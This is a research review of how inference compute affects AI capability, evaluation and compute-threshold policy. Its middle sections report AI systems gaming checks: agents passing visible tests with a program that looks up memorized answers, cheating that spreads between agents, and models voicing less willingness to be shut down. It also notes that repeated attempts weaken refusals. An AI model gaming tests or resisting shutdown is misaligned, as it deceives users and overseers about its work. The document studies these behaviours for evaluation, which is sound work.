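Recent evaluations have mostly increased the length of each attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models released up to November 2025 much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's own tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

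Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If one doubling adds five points, for example, then 25 points require 32 times as many tokens. Even at the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid only about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. AISI and Irregular also divided the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose because the extra tokens went into runs that had already gone wrong.

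These gains came from letting the model work longer within a single attempt. The model enters a command, reads the result and continues, while software summarises the earlier steps when they no longer fit into the model's input. The hidden text confirms that an attempt succeeded. Real attackers can usually check for success in a similar way, although failed attempts on a live network may alert its defenders.

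A common measure for such results is the time horizon, used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimates time horizons for an 80% chance of success on short cyber tasks. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For one recent model, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

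Models also appear to improve faster when they are given a larger token budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. AISI still uses the 2.5 million limit for its regular trend figures because, without it, models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon from the existing tasks.

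METR's 2025 study of time horizons gave models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. METR (2026) notes that a score at the plateau is undefined if performance never stops rising. This is a problem for cyber tasks, where all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. But AISI says METR's results suggest that the gains at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports a plateau for models from every release period it examined.

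A larger token budget helps partly because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI compared 211 of METR's software tasks with 78 of its own cyber tasks by the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks needed millions, and week-long tasks take billions. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

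Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising inference costs: models take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and they may use more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. A 14-hour time horizon at 50 million tokens involves both. A low token limit can make a model fail a long task much as a person would if they had to stop after an hour, so some of the measured gain from a higher limit comes from removing an artificial restriction.

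### One long run or ten shorter ones

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, also tested long runs outside cybersecurity. They used three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and ran each task ten times. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the models were told whether each answer was right, and in the other half, only that it had been saved.

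The table's second column gives the increase from a typical published budget to the study's limit. Where published budgets vary, the increase starts from the highest. The third column shows how many percentage points this increase added on average. The last two columns show results for different ways of dividing the same total budget among runs, counting a task as solved if any run solves it.

| Benchmark | Tokens per run | Gain in points | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
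|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

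The starting points explain much of the variation in the third column. Published tests of software engineering already allow long runs, so little was left to gain. When AISI raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens on the same two software benchmarks, performance improved by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, even though the limit was hundreds of times higher. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

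The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied so much that the reported spread was almost as large as the average, and the FrontierMath sample contained only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because they used one simple software framework for all tasks, and more elaborate search might produce larger gains.

Other parts of the design may overstate what a user would get. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they did not. A user with an open question would not have that feedback. Even the full 9.3-point gain would require a user who could always pick out the right answer, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most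 benchmarks. In a small trial, using a model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

The same caution applies to the last column of the table. Ten independent runs helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where answers are short and starting over takes little extra work. Scoring those answers required a reference answer or a list of criteria written by doctors, and neither would exist for a new question. For the software benchmarks, a user would need suitable tests. The software running the model also often ended a single run early because the model kept repeating the same answer, so some of the advantage of ten runs may come from using tokens that a single run left unused.

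Splitting a token budget across several runs helps only when each run still gets enough tokens to make progress. Ten runs began to outperform a single run with the same total budget at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, they did so only at 9 to 10 million tokens, close to the limit.

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from independent runs than older ones did. Among the models that gained nothing from splitting on FrontierMath, the three most recent (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten shorter runs than with one long run. The newer models also solved more tasks overall at large budgets, especially hard ones. If they differed from older models only in the kind of reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues examined, one might expect this coverage to stay level or fall. But they may also differ in pre-training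 and much else, so the comparison doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

These figures are already out of date for mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which leaves almost no room to measure what a larger budget would add. OpenAI also says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. Such problems have no answer key, but many agents could work on one in parallel and use a proof checker to discard every failed proof.

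## How more samples change a model's behaviour

Drawing more samples makes a model's rare harmful answers more likely to appear, just as it does its rare correct answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million outputs, a test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, but a service that handles 100 million queries would produce about 100 on average. Even if the true rate were three in 10,000, the test would still contain no harmful answers about 5% of the time, and the service would produce about 30,000.

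This arithmetic assumes that the rate stays the same in use. The rate can change when software picks the best of several answers, when a model reasons for longer, or when agents see each other's work.

### Forecasting rare outputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare behaviour from a small test. A query that has produced only harmless answers so far may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries where this probability is highest. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, therefore forecast how high the maximum will be once there are many more queries:

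1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.
2. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p, and take the ten highest.
3. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to a rarer share, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

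The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^-8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^-6. Then −log p, in base 10, has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Another fall of a quarter puts the riskiest of 10,000 queries at 10^-4.5, or about one in 32,000. At 100,000 queries, the probability is about one in 2,400.

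Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

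In another experiment, the researchers varied a developer's standing instructions to a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. But a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

The forecasts also assume that test queries resemble deployment queries, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt to the model. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests and fell far short of the billions of queries that large services handle. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates of one rare behaviour, extreme resource consumption, varied substantially with the prompts as well as the model. It also notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates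 how common behaviours are under realistic prompts, becomes imprecise for very rare events.

Jones and colleagues mainly forecast risk across many different queries. For repeated answers to a single query, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can estimate the probability of a rare harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting. Repeated attempts also weaken refusals, so a model that declines a harmful request once may comply on a later attempt.

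### How far best-of-N moves the outputs

A system that keeps the highest-scoring of N samples returns different answers from the model alone. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different. If p(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and q(y) is the probability that best-of-N returns it, then

KL divergence = average of log(q(y) / p(y)) over the answers that best-of-N returns

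It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For best-of-N, with natural logarithms,

KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The derivation starts by ranking all possible answers by score and defining u as the share of answers that a given answer beats. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. For the best of N samples, u tends to be close to 1 and has density N × u^(N−1), which is therefore also the ratio q/p. The logarithm of this ratio is log N + (N − 1) × log u. The average of log u for the best of N samples is −1/N, which gives the formula.

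The bound on the divergence is 1.4 for ten samples, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. Researchers had often treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large N is. For long answers that almost never repeat word for word, the formula is close to exact.

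Best-of-N can make a particular answer up to N times as likely, so rare behaviour can become much more common even when the KL divergence is small. If the scorer ranks a one-in-a-million answer above all others, best-of-100 returns it about once in 10,000 queries, which adds less than 0.001 to the divergence. If the scorer ranks it last, best-of-100 almost never returns it. A forecast based on single answers can therefore be too low or too high for a system that reranks, and an evaluator can only find out which by testing with the scorer in place.

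### When high scores stop meaning good answers

Many scorers are reward models, which are trained on comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Their scores are sometimes wrong, and picking the highest-scoring answer from many samples favours answers whose scores are too high.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true quality and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then selected answers with the smaller models and checked them against the gold one. As N grew, the gold score rose at first and then fell, closely following

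gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The peak is at d = α/(2β). If α is four times β, for example, true quality peaks at about 150 samples and then declines slowly, returning to its starting level only after about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores.

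The scorer's errors must be worse among the highest-scoring answers to explain the fall. If the errors were just normally distributed noise, true quality would keep rising, though more slowly than the score suggests. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe correct and incorrect answers as competing for the top scores. More samples help if most of the top-scoring answers are correct and do harm if most are incorrect, even when the scorer is right about most ordinary answers.

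Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N grows. Quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise. A developer can therefore search for the best N, but needs a sample of answers with true quality scores to find it.

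Accuracy can fall substantially when a reward model picks from more samples. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics questions and a reward model picked the answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Subtracting a penalty for answers that were unusual for the reward model prevented most of the fall in mathematics, and accuracy with 512 samples was 81.1%. The penalty had been trained only on the mathematics questions, and accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% when it was used.

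More human comparisons also help, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once log M is smaller, further samples add little. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 22%.

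Average quality can also improve while the number of bad answers rated as good increases. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,000 film-review prompts in which average true quality improved between one sample and 32. Over the same range, the number of unacceptable answers that the scorer rated as good rose from 104 to 210.

Pass-or-fail tests have the same weakness. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Letting agents search for longer did not close the gap,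 and the worst cases often got worse. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent earned a good score without doing what the user wanted. That label is probably too broad, since a program whose parts don't work together may just be unfinished. But a user who relies on the visible tests would accept the program either way. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had some gap.

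### When a model reasons for longer

Longer reasoning can make behaviour worse even when there is no scorer to exploit. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to look for such cases. In one, the model had to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, after reading irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned longer. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest.

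The result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves. If answers are only sorted by length, the model may have written more on questions it was already likely to get wrong. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high at every length.

Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they were willing to be switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that expressed willingness fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and hardly changed for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers highlighted this test because its trends were clear, while most of their other safety tests gave flat or noisy results. The answers are statements about a hypothetical case, and Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether the preference it expressed was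 real.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. Models of all sizes tested, from several families, were consistently more honest when they reasoned before answering. The reasoning often predicted the final answer poorly, so its arguments can't fully explain the effect. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are less stable, since rewording the question or drawing another sample changed them more easily than honest ones. An evaluator who sees one deceptive answer would therefore learn a lot from drawing a few more.

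Errors may also become less predictable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that when models reason for longer or take more actions, a larger share of their error comes from variation between runs rather than from consistent mistakes. A majority vote across runs can cancel out some of that variation, but it doesn't help an agent that acts on its first attempt. A developer who tests such an agent only once may miss failures that customers later encounter.

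These results do not support a general rule that longer reasoning makes models safer or less safe. Gema and colleagues recommend testing models across the full range of reasoning lengths.

### Agents that see each other's work

Independent samples cannot influence one another, so a model's rate of misconduct stays the same however many samples a user draws. This no longer holds when agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on programming problems, each with a faulty test that every correct program failed. They had instructions not to tailor their code to the test and to report any problem they could not solve within the rules.

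When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In another experiment, agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier programs, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by the automatic tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted program that cheated, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest programs. At the 7% rate, about one agent in a group of 16 independent agents would cheat. A developer who tested agents one at a time would therefore badly underestimate cheating in a team.

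Even without a planted cheater, a third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated when theirs did not.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. One explanation is that agents learned from the cheats both what the system tolerated and how to pass, which no honest program had done.

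Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one agent was told to cheat. None of the programs were labelled. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents warned after that point still cheated.

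Cheating carried over to new problems in some settings but not others. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results do not show how often such cheating would start in ordinary use.

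Keeping agents apart would stop cheating from spreading between them, but selecting among their answers could still make it more common in the results. Every correct program fails the faulty test, so a system that draws independent samples and keeps one that passes will return a cheat whenever any sample is a cheat. If each sample had a 7% chance of being a cheat on every problem, the system would return one 52% of the time with ten samples and more than 99% of the time with a hundred. An evaluator could calculate these rates from tests of single agents, but would have to run a team to measure how far cheating spreads within it. Vaid recommends that tests of leading models let agents see each other's graded work.

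## How far inference can replace training

Critics of training-compute thresholds assume that a model trained below the threshold can match one trained above it if given enough inference compute. Whether it can depends on how much extra inference compute is needed to make up for a given cut in training compute, and on how large a cut inference can make up for at all.

### Equal-performance curves

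Suppose a chart shows training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). An equal-performance curve joins all the combinations that give the same score. It slopes down to the right because a model with more training needs less inference. If cutting training compute to a tenth requires 1.5 more orders of magnitude of inference, the model needs about 32 times as much inference compute per task.

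The slope doesn't hold everywhere. Below some amount of training, a model cannot reach the score with any amount of inference compute, so the curve becomes vertical. Even a very well-trained model has to generate some minimum number of tokens, so the curve eventually flattens out. The curve is roughly an L with a rounded corner, and inference can replace training only near that corner. According to Epoch AI, that range often covers a few orders of magnitude.

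A formula from Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, shows how a vertical part can arise. They took a standard scaling law for pre-training and added a term for the number of samples k:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The loss here is the average of −log(pass@k) over a set of tasks, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. Suppose the two training terms, A/N^α + B/D^β, add up to more for a small model than for a large one, and call the difference g. To match a single answer from the large model, the small one needs enough samples that

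G × (1 − k^(−γ)) = g

The left-hand side never reaches G, so no number of samples is enough if g is G or more. This limit follows from the form of the equation, which Roberts and colleagues chose in advance, so it is not independent evidence of a plateau. However, the fitted equation predicted the results of further models with a relative error of 2.8%.

The same experiments show that models trained with equal compute can differ in capability when users draw many samples. A common rule of thumb is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, though developers now often train smaller models on far more tokens. Roberts and colleagues compared models close to that optimum with much smaller ones trained for longer on the same compute. When inference compute was also equal, a 37-million-parameter model could draw 27 samples for every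 two from a 455-million-parameter model. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the small model reached 49.9% coverage and the large one 27.3%. The small models also had higher coverage on the other seven tasks, though on some of them neither model exceeded 2%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

### Estimates of the exchange rate

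Much of the policy debate relies on a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table, which gives the longest span over which each technique can trade between training and inference compute. The last column below divides the inference span by the training span.

| Technique | Training compute (orders of magnitude) | Inference compute (orders of magnitude) | Inference per order of training |
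|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Smaller model, more training data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Game programs such as AlphaGo Zero use Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible moves. Pruning removes parameters from a network. Developers use pruning and longer training of smaller models mainly to replace inference compute with training compute, so that each answer takes less compute to produce.

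Repeated sampling with easy verification has the worst exchange rate in the table but by far the widest range. With a test suite or a proof checker, a user could make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute by using a million times more inference compute. When verification is hard, the tradeoff stops after a factor of ten. Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for chains of reasoning, which have since become the most common way to use extra inference compute.

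In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) apply these results to the law. They estimate that increasing inference compute by 2 to 3 orders of magnitude can replace about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, after which capabilities usually plateau. In mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 orders of magnitude of inference can replace 3 to 4 of training. They plot data from two benchmarks. In the mathematics benchmark, taking ten times as many samples had the same effect as using five times the training compute. In the coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute reduced the training compute needed by more than a factor of 100. Their general rates come from the 2023 analysis, and Villalobos is an author of both papers, so the 2025 paper does not independently confirm those rates.

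Their worked example raises the inference compute of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP, which they describe as three orders of magnitude, although it is four. The starting figure is roughly what such a model uses for one token. At 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^24 FLOP can train a model with about 91 billion parameters, which needs 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An ordinary 1,000-token answer would therefore already be about three orders of magnitude above the baseline, so a claim about "10,000 times more inference" is hard to interpret unless it specifies what counts as normal use.

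### A newer estimate and a correction

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for MIRI, published in August 2026, includes reasoning models. It combines public test results from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models by training compute into bands half an order of magnitude wide, then grouped the results in each band by the number of tokens the models used. Each point on the resulting curves is the average of the ten best scores in its group.

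On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The analysis gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but 1.6 million is only 14.4 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders. Rounding in the token counts is far too small to explain the gap. The lower figure is still within the range of 1 to 2 orders that MIRI cites from Villalobos and Atkinson.

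If the token counts cover one pass through all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the models with more training used about 560 tokens per question and the others about 8,100. Those lengths correspond to a short written answer and a long chain of reasoning, so the estimate covers only part of the range that matters to the critics. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the data don't include repeated sampling with filtering, the technique with the longest span in the 2023 table.

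The groups also contain different models from different years. A recent model in the 10^24 band may score well because of better training methods as well as extra tokens, which would make inference look like a better substitute for training than it is. Training compute for most closed models is also an estimate, and MIRI says the uncertainty is large enough to affect the rate.

### Tokens are not FLOP

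MIRI counts tokens, but a token from a smaller model takes less compute. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) compares two mathematics models trained on the same data, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. The smaller one reached comparable accuracy with about half the FLOP. Each of its tokens takes about a fifth as much compute, so it must have generated about 2.4 times as many. Counting tokens would therefore make the smaller model appear to use more than twice as much compute as the larger one.

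The same correction applies to the GPQA result. If developers scale parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. Generating 14.4 times as many tokens with this smaller model then takes only about 4.5 times as many FLOP, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more.

The correction is smaller if the models are closer in size. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have 3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters, so the larger has only 1.4 times as many, although it took nine times as much compute to train. With that size ratio, 14.4 times the tokens would take about ten times the FLOP, or one order of magnitude more. On either assumption about model size, inference is a better substitute for training than the headline figure of 1.4 suggests, at least over this one order of magnitude of training compute.

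### From 10^24 to 10^27

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord imagined a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performing like one trained with 10^27 after a 10,000-fold increase in inference. His rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so a 10,000-fold increase is worth 2.8. The table applies the other estimates to the same case, assuming each rate stays constant except where its source gives a limit.

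| Estimate | Orders of training replaced | Level reached, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb (0.7 per order) | 2.8 | 6 × 10^26 |
| MIRI, headline rate | 2.9 | 7 × 10^26 |
| MIRI, rate from its token counts | 3.5 | 3 × 10^27 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheap verification | 2 | 10^26 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, expensive verification | 1 (limit) | 10^25 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | about 2 (limit) | 10^26 |
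| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 2 to 3.2 | 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 |

Ord's number is therefore close to most of the published rates. The disagreement is over whether a rate measured across one or two orders of magnitude of training compute still holds across three. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version of the essay, keeps the example but adds that performance often plateaus after a few orders of magnitude of extra inference.

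A model near the threshold needs much less than three orders of magnitude more inference. The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is 0.2 orders below the European threshold. At rates between 1.16 and 2 orders of inference per order of training, it would need about twice its usual inference to match a model at exactly 10^25. Matching the largest models would take much more, because some of them were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

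### Where the trade runs out

The strongest evidence that inference can replace a large amount of training comes from competition mathematics. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, a model trained with far less compute than the European threshold outscored Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a set of 500 questions. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the threshold. The small models in these tests used 100 to 1,000 times less total compute, counting both training and inference, than the larger models they beat. But these results depended on heavy tuning for competition mathematics.

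Small models often learn from larger ones through distillation, which makes such comparisons harder to interpret. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute. If the smaller model's total leaves out the larger model's compute, inference can seem to replace training that was actually done on the larger model.

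Ord's own evidence for a long span is that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much inference compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. They are different models, so this does not show that either one kept improving over the whole range. He also suggests that OpenAI's deep research, which is based on o3, may outperform a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while technically staying below that figure, but he offers no measurement.

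Repeated sampling from small models eventually stops paying off. In *Inference Scaling Laws*, it was the best use of a small inference budget, but the small models' accuracy then levelled off and larger models did better. The fitted relation between the budget C, in FLOP per question, and the best model size N is

log C = 1.19 × log N + 2.03

with logarithms to base 10. A model ten times larger thus becomes the best choice when the budget is about 15 times larger. Brown and colleagues' Pythia models, which solved no programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts, are an extreme case of the same limit.

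For longer reasoning, MIRI found that scores levelled off or fell at high token counts in every half-year of model releases. The token count at which scores peaked generally rose over time, with a test of long-document reasoning the only significant exception. The score at each token count is an average over whichever models used that many tokens, so a fall at the high end may come from weaker, more verbose models rather than from any one model getting worse with a larger budget. AISI did vary each model's budget in its cyber tests, and found no plateau in any of ten models up to 50 million tokens.

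The gpt-oss pair allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released both models on the same day. Their estimated training compute is 5.5 × 10^23 and 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so both are below the European threshold. The larger model scored higher at every token budget on every benchmark MIRI examined.

The smaller model could not always narrow the gap by reasoning for longer. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service. The larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks, where extra inference added to the benefit of training instead of replacing it. The estimates of these gains are rough because each comes from only two settings of reasoning effort.

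### How a little reasoning training changes the rate

Reasoning training can change how much training compute a model's inference can replace, and in the first reasoning models it took very little compute. Besides its higher GPQA score, o1-high scored 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 50%. Epoch AI estimates that spending the compute used for reasoning training on further pre-training instead would have changed performance very little. Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

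MIRI cites an estimate that reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. A developer that had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training could add 10% for reasoning training and still be just below 10^25 FLOP.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) separates two sources of this gain. Reinforcement learning (RL) made answers somewhat better at the same length, but most of the improvement came from letting the model make productive use of reasoning chains about 30 times longer. He estimates that total training compute rose by about 1%, while the compute needed for each use at the new level rose 30-fold. The threshold counts only the increase in training compute.

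Ord then uses charts that OpenAI published for o1 to estimate how performance scales with inference compute and RL compute. On AIME, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so by extrapolation, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. A later chart for o3 roughly fits this estimate, with 10,000 times more RL compute raising accuracy from 26% to 88%.

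These increases added little to total training compute because reasoning training started so small. If reasoning training uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once it uses as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. An increase that large would be hard to fit below a threshold that counts all training compute.

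Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects mainly that Ord's data are limited, because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. RL methods have also probably improved since. In one smaller-scale study, a newer RL algorithm improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one. Epoch AI also points out that RL lets models complete some tasks that no amount of inference had made possible before. However, Ord's figures mostly leave out best-of-N sampling, so they may understate what extra inference can do.

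How well reasoning training works also depends on pre-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where an engine can check every move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, the pre-training loss predicted performance after RL. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster per unit of RL compute, and a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model showed the same pattern.

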